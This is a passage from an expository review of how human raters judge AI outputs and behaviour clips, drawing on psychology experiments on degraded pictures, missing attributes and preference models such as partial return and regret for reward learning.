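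People don't always know what they would have noticed. They spot a reversed N among normal Ns at once, yet when all the Ns are normal, they check them one by one before concluding that none is reversed. False beliefs about memory can also affect people's judgments. Strack and colleagues told some participants that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and told others the opposite. In a later memory test, people were more likely to say that a word had not been on the list if it was of the kind they believed to be memorable, in effect reasoning that they would have remembered it. Similarly, raters who overestimate how well they check could be too quick to conclude that an output has no errors because they noticed none.

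Mazor also notes that when researchers degrade a picture, people are less confident in judging that a target is absent than that it is present. This difference shrinks or reverses when researchers distract people instead, for example by showing the target just after another one. Mazor suggests that people can often tell when their attention has lapsed but cannot tell how much of the signal is missing from a degraded picture.

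A simulation shows how this could work. The average impression is 0 without a target and 3 with one, but the impression a target produces varies from trial to trial. A simulated person who cannot sense this variation must use the same criterion throughout. One who can sense it knows that a target would produce an impression of about 4 at a good moment and about 2 at a bad one, and so sets the criterion at 2 for good moments and 1 for bad ones. An impression of 0.5 is then 1.5 below the criterion at a good moment, which justifies a confident "no", but only 0.5 below it at a bad one. People who overestimate the effect of attention will adjust too much and become more confident about absence than about presence, a pattern that one distraction experiment found.

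Raters may show a similar contrast. They may notice that they skimmed the last page of an answer and can then doubt their verdict, but if they read every line of a log that omits the errors, they have no lapse of attention to notice.

### From gratings to AI outputs

The calculations apply to any judge who approves or rejects on noisy evidence. If a poor view makes raters' impressions noisier and the raters do not raise their criterion for approval enough, more bad outputs will pass. Raters who overestimate their ability to find errors will be too confident in the outputs that pass.

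Comparing outputs in pairs does not stop raters from assuming that a fault they didn't find isn't there, because they often compare two outputs by looking for faults in each. Suppose two programs both contain an error, and a rater has a 90% chance of finding the one in A, which is easy to read, and a 30% chance of finding the one in B. The rater will find only A's error 63% of the time and only B's 3% of the time. Unless the rater allows for B being harder to check, they will usually prefer B.

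The laboratory experiments cannot predict whether a particular group of raters will be too lenient, or by how much. Even within vision, people were overconfident about some peripheral judgments and underconfident about others. The participants also judged one simple feature hundreds of times, each time after a glimpse of less than half a second. A rater who reviews a program can reread it, run it and reason about it, but rarely learns whether the judgment was right.

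The analogy with unattended gratings is weakest for text that a rater never reads. Observers still form an impression of a grating they aren't attending to, and noise can push that impression over the criterion. Raters form no impression of a paragraph they skip, so any belief about it must come from the rest of the output and from what such paragraphs usually contain.

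## How people fill in what is blurred or hidden

People who see only part of something usually still judge the whole, by combining what they can see with what they expect of things of that kind. Psychologists often describe this with a Bayesian model, which uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much a judge should rely on what they see and how much on what they expect. The model shows when a poor view only weakens a preference between two options and when it reverses the preference.

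### A weighted average of evidence and expectation

Researchers call a judge's expectation before seeing an item the prior. Suppose a rater believes that the quality of outputs, on a scale from 0 to 10, varies around a mean m with a standard deviation τ. The rater's impression x of one output varies around its true quality with a standard deviation σ, which is the noise. If both follow a normal distribution, the most accurate estimate of that output's quality is

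estimate = w × x + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight w is the share of the estimate that comes from what the rater sees. If τ is 2 and σ is 1, w is 4/5, or 0.8, and the estimate stays close to the impression. If blur raises σ to 4, w falls to 4/20, or 0.2, and most of the estimate comes from the prior. If the rater sees nothing, w is zero and the estimate equals m.

Estimates move towards the average as the view gets worse. Psychologists call this central tendency. Ashourian and Loewenstein (2011), in *Bayesian Inference Underlies the Contraction Bias in Delayed Comparison Tasks*, trace it to Harry Hollingworth, who in 1910 showed people a square card and, after a short delay, asked them to pick one of the same size. People picked cards that were too large for the smaller squares and too small for the larger ones.

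*The central tendency bias in color perception* (Olkkonen, McCarthy and Allred, 2014) later found that people's judgments of a colour moved further towards the average hue when the colour sample was noisier or when they had to remember it for longer. *Stimulus Distribution Shapes Color and Vibrotactile Perception* (Aizenman, Gaff and Voudouris, 2025) found this central tendency again for colour, and also for the strength of vibrations on the skin. In the model of length judgments in *Shared perception is different from individual perception* (2022), people with less precise perception give answers closer to the average of the series.

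### When both options are equally hard to see

Suppose output A has a true quality of 8 and output B a true quality of 6, and raters have a prior with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The table shows what happens as the noise on both outputs increases.

| Noise (σ) | Weight on what raters see | Average estimate of A | Average estimate of B | Raters who choose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 100% |
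| 1 | 0.8 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 64% |

The gap between the average estimates shrinks from 2 points to 0.4, but A stays ahead. The pull towards the prior does not change any choice by itself, because it scales both impressions by the same weight and so preserves their order. Raters choose A less often only because of the noise, as in the earlier signal detection examples. The pull does affect ratings and answers about how much better A is, so raters with a poor view should call fewer pairs clear-cut.

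Ratings of faces in sunglasses show this kind of shrinkage. In one experiment from *Unveiling the “Less is More” paradox* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2025), 36 students rated faces on a nine-point scale. Sunglasses lowered the average for attractive faces from 6.04 to 5.78 and raised the average for unattractive faces from 3.89 to 4.32. The gap narrowed from 2.16 points to 1.46, but attractive faces still scored higher on average. The effect depends on which part of the face is hidden. In a Japanese study, *Impact of face masks and sunglasses on attractiveness, trustworthiness, and familiarity*, sunglasses greatly weakened the difference between attractive and unattractive faces, but masks barely changed it.

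The noise can also depend on the question. Kuraguchi and Ashida (2015), in *Beauty and cuteness in peripheral vision*, showed students two faces for a tenth of a second, one on each side of the point they were looking at. Some students chose the more beautiful face and others the cuter one. Beauty choices matched earlier ratings about equally well at 2 and 10 degrees from the centre of gaze. Cuteness choices became less accurate with distance, and at 10 degrees men did no better than chance. The two tasks used almost the same high-rated and low-rated faces, so the same view contained enough information to judge beauty but too little to judge cuteness.

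Peripheral vision is blurry, so Kuraguchi and Ashida also showed new participants faces at the centre of gaze with a matching amount of blur. This mild blur did not change ratings of beauty or cuteness, which suggests that something else about peripheral vision made cuteness hard to judge. The study used only ten faces, and 13 people contributed usable data on cuteness in the first experiment.

A gap can also widen if people expect items to fall into two groups. Suppose a rater thinks programs are equally likely to be bad, with quality around 2, or good, with quality around 8, and that each group has a standard deviation of 1. If σ is also 1, impressions of 4 and 6 lead to estimates of 3.1 and 6.9, because the first program seems like a fairly good member of the bad group and the second like a fairly poor member of the good group. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function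 in Human Representation* (2025) reports such a pattern in judgments of probability, where people's estimates moved towards each peak from both sides when the values they saw clustered around two peaks.

### When one option is harder to see than the other

Unequal visibility can reverse a preference. Suppose a rater has a clear view of an output with a true quality of 4 and a very poor view of one with a true quality of 3. The prior mean is 5, and the weight on what the rater sees of the second output is 0.2. The average estimate of the poorly visible output is then

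0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6

This is higher than 4, so the worse output usually wins. With a σ of 4, estimates vary across raters with a standard deviation of 0.2 × 4, or 0.8, and about 77% of raters prefer the worse output. A poorly visible output with a true quality of 7 gets an average estimate of 5.4 and loses to a clearly visible 6 about 77% of the time. Hiding part of an output helps it if it is worse than raters expect and hurts it if it is better.

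This error is a bias for any one pair, but the raters are reasoning correctly. If their prior is accurate, poorly visible outputs that give an impression of 3 have an average quality of 4.6, because many of them are better than they look. The overestimates and underestimates cancel out across many different outputs, but not across many raters who judge the same output.

Ashourian and Loewenstein tested this account with pairs of bars. Nine students saw a horizontal bar for one second, then a blank screen for one second, then another bar that stayed up until they said which was longer. Because they had to remember the first bar, their impression of it was noisier. In about half the trials, the two bars were secretly the same length. In these trials, the students called the first bar longer about 60% of the time when the bars were shortest and 28% of the time when they were longest. They remembered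 short bars as longer than they were and long bars as shorter.

The bias depended on the range of bar lengths that people had seen. One group saw first bars of 150 to 600 pixels and another saw first bars of 50 to 200 pixels. A 175-pixel bar was among the shortest for the first group, which tended to remember it as longer than it was, and among the longest for the second, which tended to remember it as shorter. People learned what to expect quickly, since the bias was as strong in the first 20 equal-length trials as in the last 20.

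Adding noise to one side of the comparison strengthened the bias. In another experiment, people had to memorise a sequence of four colours between the two bars in a random half of the trials. According to a fitted line, the share who called the first bar longer fell from the shortest bars to the longest by about 19 percentage points without this task and by 63 points with it. People did not know whether the colours would appear until after the first bar had gone, so the prior must have affected their judgment when they recalled or compared the bars, not when they first saw them. The model does not explain why people also called the second bar longer somewhat more often than the first overall, and Ashourian and Loewenstein subtracted this tendency before fitting the model.

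*Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) describes a theory in which the senses represent common values more precisely than rare ones. In this theory, blur and low contrast pull estimates towards the common values people expect, but noise from memory delays, brief exposure or limited attention pushes estimates away from them. In the experiments with bars and colours, however, longer memory delays or distraction strengthened the pull towards the average. The simple formula is therefore better supported for degraded pictures than for hurried or inattentive viewing.

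### Ratings of incomplete photographs

The bars and colours had a correct answer that the experimenters could measure. Rating photographs of faces is closer to rating AI images, because people judge how good something looks and have strong expectations about the missing parts. *Humans judge faces in incomplete photographs as physically more attractive* (Orghian and Hidalgo, 2020) reports seven online experiments on such judgments. In the first, 417 people rated 96 faces on a scale from 1 to 10. Each person saw the photographs in one of four versions: complete, reduced to an eighth of their width, blurred, or with only the left third of the face visible. The table shows how average ratings differed from those of the complete photographs.

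| Judgment | Small | Blurred | One third visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | +0.25 | +0.46 | +0.92 |
| Warmth | −0.18 | −0.10 | +0.38 |
| Knowledgeableness | −0.10 | −0.18 | +0.41 |

Blur made people look more attractive but less warm and less knowledgeable, so it could raise or lower ratings of the same picture depending on the question. Participants in the four groups reported similar moods, so the higher attractiveness ratings did not come from enjoying the task more.

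Blur and small size also hide wrinkles and pimples, which would make a face look better even if viewers imagined nothing. So for the second experiment, Orghian and Hidalgo divided each photograph into 400 squares and removed 150 at random. They made 100 versions of each face, so the gaps covered good and bad features alike. Attractiveness ratings still rose, by 2.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Half faces gained 2.1 points, but faces made by joining one half to its mirror image lost 10.1. This suggests that viewers of half a face did not simply imagine the other half as its reflection.

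People also favour degraded faces when they compare them directly with clearer ones. In *Face perception loves a challenge*, Sadr and Krowicki (2019) asked people to rank faces by attractiveness, and faces ranked higher when the researchers blurred them, reduced their contrast or covered half of them. This task resembles preference labelling in which raters see some outputs less clearly than others. Sadr and Krowicki suggest that a simplified picture fits people's idea of a face more easily and that people find this fit pleasant. If so, the preference may not depend on any belief about the missing parts.

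Orghian and Hidalgo next asked people to rate how cute dogs were, how beautiful flowers were and how attractive landscapes were, with and without missing squares. In later experiments, the researchers compared typical with atypical human faces and turned faces sideways or upside down. All of these experiments removed squares in the same way and used a scale from 0 to 100. The table lists the results in order of how highly people rated the complete pictures.

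| Pictures | Complete | Incomplete | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical human faces | 39.6 | 45.0 | +5.4 |
| Human faces, upright (seventh experiment) | 45.2 | 48.7 | +3.5 |
| Human faces, upright (second experiment) | 48.4 | 51.3 | +2.9 |
| Human faces, sideways | 49.6 | 49.9 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Human faces, upside down | 50.1 | 50.1 | 0.0 |
| Typical human faces | 53.0 | 55.2 | +2.2 |
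| Landscapes | 55.6 | 54.4 | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Flowers | 66.5 | 62.7 | −3.8 |
| Dog faces | 71.0 | 67.0 | −4.0 |

Orghian and Hidalgo propose that viewers fill in the missing details of a human face from a typical one. Typical faces are attractive, so this raises ratings, and it helps atypical faces most because they differ most from what viewers imagine. Turning a face upside down makes it harder to see as a whole, which could stop viewers from filling it in this way. Orghian and Hidalgo also suggest that people have no equally clear idea of a typical dog, flower or landscape.

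The pattern in the table may partly have a simpler explanation, which is that unsure viewers moved their ratings towards the middle of the scale whatever the picture showed. Missing squares generally raised low ratings and lowered high ones, and upside-down faces, which already averaged 50, had little room to move. But ratings of typical human faces moved away from the middle, from 53.0 to 55.2. In the first experiment, showing only a third of the face also raised ratings of knowledgeableness from 5.89 to 6.30, on a scale with a midpoint of 5.5. Viewers seem to have a favourable expectation of human faces as well.

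In the fourth experiment, Orghian and Hidalgo tried to change expectations directly. They told some participants that other people had rated all the faces above average, told others that the faces were below average, and told the rest nothing. Incomplete faces scored 50.5 with the favourable message, 45.0 with the unfavourable one and 48.3 with none, so these ratings moved in the direction the formula predicts. But both messages raised the ratings of complete faces, from 41.2 with no message to 47.5 with the favourable one and 43.0 with the unfavourable one. The advantage of incomplete faces therefore shrank from 7.1 points to 3.0 with the favourable message and 2.0 with the unfavourable one.

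Orghian and Hidalgo conclude that positive expectations are not the main cause of the bias. The formula does not explain why an unfavourable message would make complete faces look better. However, different groups rated each version and may have used the scale differently. The same complete, upright faces averaged 48.4, 41.2 and 45.2 in three experiments without a message, so part of the unusually large 7.1-point advantage may come from a group that gave low ratings. A fifth experiment ruled out another possible reason for liking incomplete faces, finding no sign that people thought these faces looked more like their own.

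### What people imagine in the gap

Ratings show only indirectly what viewers imagine. Kramer and Jones (2022), in *Incomplete faces are completed using a more average face*, tested this more directly by showing 110 people the upper or lower half of 60 faces. Next to each half was a complete face, and participants adjusted the half missing from the first image until it matched how they thought the person really looked. The 21 steps ranged from a shape halfway to that of an average face to one exaggerated by the same amount.

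Participants chose lower halves that were on average 19% of the way from the person's real face to the average face, and upper halves that were 17% of the way. The shift was larger for faces that other people had rated as atypical. This central tendency in the imagined shapes supports the explanation by Orghian and Hidalgo. But average faces are also attractive, so Kramer and Jones could not tell whether participants imagined a more average face or a better-looking one. Kramer and Jones also changed only the shape of the face, so the experiment doesn't show whether people imagine smoother skin.

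Gao, Cao and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities. In their second experiment, 32 students imagined the eyes behind a pair of sunglasses and then chose between average eyes, eyes from an attractive face and eyes from an unattractive one. They chose the average eyes about half the time, compared with the third expected from guessing. When they chose other eyes, they more often picked attractive ones for attractive faces and unattractive ones for unattractive faces. The visible part of a face therefore seems to influence what people expect of the hidden part. Even this test is not decisive, because the average eyes may have been the most attractive of the three.

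Knowing the face changed what people imagined. In a third experiment, students had already seen some of the faces without sunglasses. For these faces, they chose the person's real eyes 48% of the time and average eyes 28% of the time. Hiding the eyes no longer reliably raised attractiveness ratings for familiar faces, though it did raise the ratings students predicted for the whole face when the face was unfamiliar. This difference between familiar and unfamiliar faces was not statistically significant, so the evidence that familiarity removes the bias is weak.

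The idea of an average face also cannot explain why some parts bias ratings much more than others. In a separate project, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Crucial Role of the Eyes in Predicting Facial Attractiveness from Parts*, asked students to imagine whole faces from parts of 90 photographs of men and rate their attractiveness on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the top half overestimated the attractiveness of the whole face by 0.98 points, but the same students made no consistent error when they saw the bottom half. In a second study, the overestimate was 0.86 points from the eyes, 0.53 from the nose and an insignificant 0.04 from the mouth.

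When people saw only the eyes, they overestimated the attractiveness of the face more if the eyes were attractive, which is the opposite of a pull towards the average. They seem to have assumed that the rest of the face was as attractive as the part they could see, or nearly so. When they saw only the mouth, their errors looked more like a pull towards the average, because they underestimated faces whose hidden eyes were attractive and overestimated those whose hidden eyes were not. Two croppings of the same photograph can therefore produce different biases, even if both hide about half of it.

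### Why the direction changes

A face covering can itself create expectations. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, Miyazaki and Kawahara found that surgical-style masks made Japanese women's faces look less attractive, and suggested that viewers associated masks with illness. *Unveiling why race does not affect the mask effect on attractiveness* describes how people came to see mask wearers as neutral or even healthy during the pandemic. Later studies often found that masks raised attractiveness, especially for faces that people had rated as unattractive.

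The change in attitudes is probably not the only reason the results differ. Gao, Cao and colleagues found that masks raised ratings as early as 2019, but they used black cloth masks, which may not have suggested illness. In *When less is not more*, opaque masks raised attractiveness ratings and transparent ones did not. This suggests that hiding the lower face matters more than wearing a mask, although transparent masks can also distort the features behind them.

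Kramer and Jones warn that some of the mask results may be statistical artefacts. Researchers often divide faces into attractive and unattractive groups using one set of ratings and then collect new ratings with masks. Some faces enter the unattractive group partly because their first ratings happened to be too low, so their next ratings tend to rise with or without a mask. The reverse happens in the attractive group, where ratings tend to fall. To measure the effect of a mask, researchers therefore also need a second set of ratings without masks.

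Under this formula, a rater's expectations can reverse the direction of the effect. In the earlier example, a rater with a prior mean of 5 gave a poorly visible output with a true quality of 3 an estimate of 4.6, so it beat a clearly visible 4. If the rater suspects that developers hide parts of outputs because they are bad, the prior mean for such outputs might be 2. With the same picture and the same amount of noise, the estimate is then 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the output loses.

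A correction for missing information therefore needs to be based on ratings of the same kind of material, on the same question, by similar raters. This applies to product descriptions with missing attributes and to short clips as much as to photographs. In Orghian and Hidalgo's second experiment, missing squares raised the average rating of human faces by 2.9 points but lowered that of dogs by 4.0. Subtracting 2.9 points from every picture with missing squares would return the faces to their full-view average but put the dogs 6.9 points below their own.

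## Comparing options when parts are missing

Written descriptions can be incomplete, just as pictures can. Suppose two AI coding assistants, A and B, have each written a program and a short report on it. Both reports include the program's running time, but only A's gives the number of tests passed, and only B's gives the memory used. A rater can compare the running times directly, but must judge A's test results and B's memory use without the matching figure from the other program.

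Psychologists would call running time a common attribute, because both options have a value for it. Tests passed and memory use are unique attributes, because only one option has a value for each. Experiments on students' grades and on shopping show that people rely heavily on common attributes, even when this makes their choices inconsistent.

### The pull of the common attribute

Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, asked people to compare pairs of students and predict how their college grades would differ. For example, both students had a score for English skills, but one also had a score for quantitative aptitude and the other had a score for the need to achieve success. Participants gave more weight to the score both students had than to the scores only one had.

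Slovic and MacPhillamy attribute this to effort. It is easy to see which of two English scores is higher, but weighing an English score against an ambition score requires some idea of what each is worth. Relying more on the easy comparison can be sensible, but it makes an attribute's importance depend on which values are missing. An English score then counts for more when the other student has one too.

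### Preferences that go in a circle

Kivetz and Simonson (2000), in *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, showed that missing information about options can make people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They recruited about 3,000 people at an airport and a science museum for a series of studies. One set of options was three portable computers with similar prices.

| | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C |
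|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (market range 85–200 MHz) | missing | 166 | 100 |
| Memory (market range 4–32 MB) | 12 | missing | 24 |
| Battery life (market range 1–11 hours) | 8 | 3 | missing |

Participants chose between two computers at a time. They saw the market ranges, and the instructions warned them that some information might be missing, as in real life. Each pair has one common attribute. A has better battery life than B, B is faster than C, and C has more memory than A. Someone who always follows the common attribute will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

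This can happen even when people consider the other attributes. Suppose a buyer scores each value from −1 at the worst end of its market range to +1 at the best end, and counts a missing value as zero. With equal weights, A scores −0.03, B −0.19 and C −0.31, so the buyer prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. If the buyer gives double weight to the attribute known for both options in a pair, the last preference reverses and the buyer prefers C to A.

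| Pair | Common attribute | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Battery life | A +0.37, B −0.79 | A |
| B and C | Speed | B +0.22, C −1.05 | B |
| C and A | Memory | C +0.12, A −0.46 | C |

In one test, each participant made all three choices, mixed in with unrelated questions. The choices formed the predicted circle for 26 of 94 people (28%) choosing computers, 14% of 142 choosing yogurts, and 12% of 131 choosing cordless phones. Guessing would produce circles in both directions equally often, but at most about 1% of people in any category made choices that formed the reverse circle. Kivetz and Simonson think these figures understate the effect, because people who remember their earlier choices may try to be consistent.

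They therefore also ran a version in which different people judged each pair. The table shows how many chose the option with the better common attribute.

| Category | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable computers | 62% | 64% | 79% |
| Health clubs | 66% | 65% | 70% |
| Yogurts | 61% | 69% | 70% |
| Cordless phones | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| Candidates for Congress | 63% | 71% | 66% |

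Kivetz and Simonson multiply the three shares to estimate what share of people would choose in a circle. For computers, this gives 0.62 × 0.64 × 0.79, or 31%, compared with 3% for the reverse circle. The calculation assumes that a person's choices in different pairs are independent, which is hard to check when each person sees only one pair.

Majority preferences can also form a circle when every individual is consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the 18th century. Anyone with a consistent ranking can make at most two of the three choices in the table, so among such people the three percentages can add up to no more than 200. They add up to 205 for computers, 201 for health clubs and between 194 and 200 for the rest. Consistent individuals could therefore nearly explain these results, but only if almost all of them held one of the three rankings, out of six possible, that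 produce two of the choices. The test in which each person made all three choices is stronger evidence that individuals contradict themselves.

A cycle in majority preferences matters for preference labels even if each rater is consistent, because a reward model's scores cannot put A above B, B above C and C above A.

### How people treat a missing value

Before this work, researchers had proposed that people might mark an option down for a missing value, infer the value from other information, or ignore it. A fixed rule of this kind cannot produce circular preferences by itself. Computer A has the same memory and battery life in every pair, and its speed is always missing. If people always subtracted the same amount for the missing speed, or always guessed the same speed, they would value A the same whichever computer they compared it with. The same would be true of B and C, so people would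 rank all three consistently.

People must therefore treat the same option differently depending on what they compare it with. To study how, Kivetz and Simonson asked 115 museum visitors to explain their choices in writing. Visitors cited common attributes as reasons for their choice in 59% of cases and unique attributes in 40%. They also judged missing values more harshly when the option was worse on the common attribute. They held the missing value against these options in 20% of cases and explicitly excused it in 1%, compared with 10% and 12% for options that were better on the common attribute.

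One health club in the study had no information on driving time. When price was the attribute given for both clubs and this club was cheaper, 15% of visitors held the missing driving time against it and 10% said driving time did not matter. When the attribute given for both was the range of exercise machines and the other club had the better range, 24% held the missing time against it and nobody said it did not matter. Fewer than 40 people judged each pair, but the pattern was similar across most of the missing values. In another study, 64 people thought aloud while choosing. They held a missing value against an option in 42% of cases when the option was worse on the attribute given for both, and in 28% when it was better.

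Kivetz and Simonson suggest that people form a tentative preference from the common attribute and then interpret the gaps to support it. People's explanations fit this account but do not prove it, because they may have chosen first and looked for reasons afterwards. Either way, a rater explaining a label in writing could describe a gap in the losing output as decisive even though they would have excused the same gap in the winner.

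Two further experiments tested whether people were inferring the missing values. In one, participants saw all three options and then learned that one was out of stock. Everyone had the same information, so they had no reason to infer different values for the same computer in different pairs. Preferences still formed a circle, with majorities of 65%, 68% and 65% for computers and 66%, 64% and 63% for yogurts. This result does not rule out inferences that change with the comparison, such as assuming that A is as fast as whichever computer is still in stock.

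The other experiment tested whether people fill a gap with a typical value, as they seem to do when they imagine the hidden parts of a face. The researchers replaced the missing values with numbers near the middle of each range, such as 140 MHz for A's speed and 16 MB for B's memory. B then beat A on two of the three attributes, and 64% of participants chose B. Majorities also chose C over B and A over C, reversing the original circle of preferences. If participants in the original study had filled the gaps with average values, most should have chosen B over A, but 62% chose A.

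Participants usually noticed a gap rather than ignoring it, but they did not work out what might fill it. In a memory test, they correctly recalled which values were missing in 97% of cases, but they explicitly mentioned an inference about only 12% of the missing values on average.

### What makes the effect weaker or stronger

Warnings do not seem to help. Slovic and MacPhillamy warned people not to give the common score too much weight, but this did not reduce the effect. According to Kivetz and Simonson, Slovic and MacPhillamy also tried putting all the scores on the same scale, giving feedback after each judgment and paying people to weight the scores equally, without success. In the later experiments, preferences were about as circular when the researchers described each computer in a sentence that did not mention the missing values as when they used a table with visible gaps.

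Asking people to rate the importance of each attribute before they saw a pair of options had more effect. When Kivetz and Simonson did this with 150 people, the share who chose computer B over C fell from 64% to 43%, so the preferences no longer formed a circle. The evidence for yogurts is mixed. The share who chose C over A fell from 70% to 50%, but the share who chose B over C rose from 69% to 80%. A scoring guide that fixes the weights before raters see any outputs might have a similar effect, although this experiment did not test one.

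People who enjoy thinking hard were also less affected. The researchers divided 190 participants into two groups by their scores on a questionnaire measuring this trait, called need for cognition. In the low-scoring group, 75% chose computer B over C and 81% chose yogurt C over A, compared with 46% and 40% in the high-scoring group. High scorers still followed the common attribute in some other pairs, such as computers A and C, where 82% chose C.

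Choices that feel easy may be more biased than difficult ones. When 170 people rated the difficulty of their choices, those who called a choice easy picked the option with the better common attribute 68% of the time, compared with 57% for those who called it difficult. Developers sometimes keep only labels that express a clear preference, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. This can remove unstable labels, but it could leave a higher proportion of biased ones if a clear preference comes from one easy comparison.

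The effect can also carry over to later choices with nothing missing. Kivetz and Simonson had 348 people make two choices with missing values and then a third with complete information. In the yogurt test, the common attribute in the first two pairs was taste for some people and vitamin content for others. Both groups then chose between a yogurt that scored higher on taste and one with more vitamins. Their choices differed by 26 percentage points, in favour of whichever attribute had been common before. The same test with computers gave a difference of 15 points. After ten minutes of unrelated tasks, the differences were 23 and 12 points, although the 12-point difference was not statistically significant.

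Even a full-information label may depend on what the rater judged earlier. A rater who has just judged many incomplete pairs may now give more weight to the attributes shown for both options, and so may judge a complete pair differently from a rater who starts fresh.

### Clips that leave out what comes next

Developers who train robots and game-playing programs often show raters two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. Even an uncut clip can end before raters see where the behaviour leads, which is what matters most. This problem is smaller when raters judge a chatbot's complete answer to one question, but it returns when they judge only a few steps of an AI agent's work on a long task.

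To learn from such labels, a developer needs an assumption about how raters score a clip. The usual one is that they add up the rewards within it. A reward is a number for how good or bad one step is, and the sum over a clip is its partial return:

R = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1)

Here T is the number of steps in the clip. The developer uses this sum as the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry model.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider the situations in which a clip starts and ends. They propose a score based on regret, which measures how much worse the behaviour was than the best possible behaviour. If V*(s) is the total reward that a perfect player would collect from situation s onwards, and chance plays no part, then

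regret = V*(start) − [R + V*(end)]

In the Bradley–Terry model, regret then counts as a negative score, so the clip with less regret is more likely to win.

Their example has two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the other, the car starts in danger and escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash loses 100 points, a scrape loses 5, and nothing else affects the score. The table also includes the bootstrapped return, which adds the value of the clip's final state to the rewards in the clip.

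| | Heading for a crash | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the starting situation | 0 | −5 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| Value of the final situation | −100 | 0 |
| Regret (lower is better) | 100 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | −100 | −5 |

If raters judged by partial return, they would choose the clip that ends just before the crash more than 99% of the time, because the car has not yet lost any points. If they judged by regret, they would almost always choose the clip in which the car escapes.

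When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues define regret by the quality of each decision and leave out luck:

regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

Q*(s, a) is the average total reward from taking action a in situation s and playing perfectly afterwards. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and pays out $1 on average. Buying it has a regret of $1 whether the ticket wins or loses, but buying has a higher partial return than not buying in any clip where the ticket pays out more than $2.

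### Whether people look beyond the clip

Knox and colleagues tested these ideas with a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and usually lost a point or two for each move. Participants recruited online learned the rules, practised driving the van and compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

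To separate the effect of the reward in a clip from the effect of what might follow it, the researchers grouped pairs of clips by their difference in partial return, the points scored within a clip. If people considered only partial return, nothing else should affect their choices within a group. In the two groups with enough suitable data, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more between start and end. The correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups, so people were clearly considering more than partial return, though the change in prospects was far from the only influence on their choices.

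Regret also predicted the preferences slightly better than partial return did. Its cross-entropy loss, a measure of average prediction error, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person actually made. The game was deliberately hard to play perfectly, so people could often recognise a bad move without knowing the best one.

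The choice of score matters more when the developer uses the score to learn rewards. With about 18 to 90 preferences, rewards fitted under the regret assumption produced a van that performed almost perfectly more often than those fitted under the other assumption. With about 180 or more, rewards fitted under either assumption always did.

Partial return has another weakness, which more labels do not necessarily fix. Suppose a van loses one point per move, but a developer's fitted rewards give it one point per move instead. The change adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But a van that earns a point for every move may do best by never reaching its destination. Clips that end early, because the van has arrived or hit a sheep, can help distinguish the two cases. Knox and colleagues prove that ideal data generated by regret do not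 have this ambiguity.

### Separating goals from beliefs about the future

Regret assumes that raters know what a perfect player would do next. If they are wrong about this, a developer can mistake their false beliefs for goals. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. In one clip it takes one step left, and in another it takes two steps towards the treasure. A rater may prefer the first clip because they believe the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure. If the grid does not wrap around and the developer assumes the rater knows this, the fitted rewards will suggest that the rater wants the robot on the left.

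Marklund and Van Roy propose using the bootstrapped return instead:

score = R + V(end)

V is the rater's estimate of the reward still to come, and it may be wrong. The developer fits both the rewards and V to the labels, then trains the robot on the rewards alone. In the treasure example, V would be high at the left edge because the rater expects the robot to reach the treasure from there, but the reward at the left edge would stay low.

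Rewards can be separated from V because rewards count at every step of a clip, while V counts only at the end. If two clips end in the same situation, V cancels out, so only the rewards along the way can explain a preference between them. Comparing clips that end in different situations then provides information about V.

A simulation tested the method on a grid of 25 squares. Two simulated raters wanted a robot to reach the same corner and stay there, but only one believed that the grid wrapped around. They made different choices as a result, but the method recovered the same goal from both. It took roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error in the rewards to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger differences in V slowed learning, and comparing only clips that ended in the same place sped it up.

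The bootstrapped return also works if raters judge by partial return, since V is then zero everywhere. But if the developer assumes that raters ignore the future and they do not, the raters' expectations end up in the rewards. A program that learns chess from such labels could treat capturing the queen as a goal in itself, even though raters liked the capture only because it usually helps to win.

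Marklund and Van Roy support their proposal with proofs and with simulations in which the raters follow the formula exactly. They have no results from human raters. The method corrects only for mistaken beliefs about what happens after a clip. It assumes that the rater's score uses the real events within the clip, so it would not correct for a log that omits an error message.

### Three ways to change how raters judge clips

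A developer can also try to get raters to judge the way the training method assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to do this, mostly with the same delivery game. They showed people extra numbers about each clip, trained them to calculate a particular score, or changed the wording of the question. The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule each intervention was meant to encourage. The first figure in each cell is for a control group.

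| Intervention | People per group | Choices that match partial return | Choices that match regret |
|---|---|---|---|
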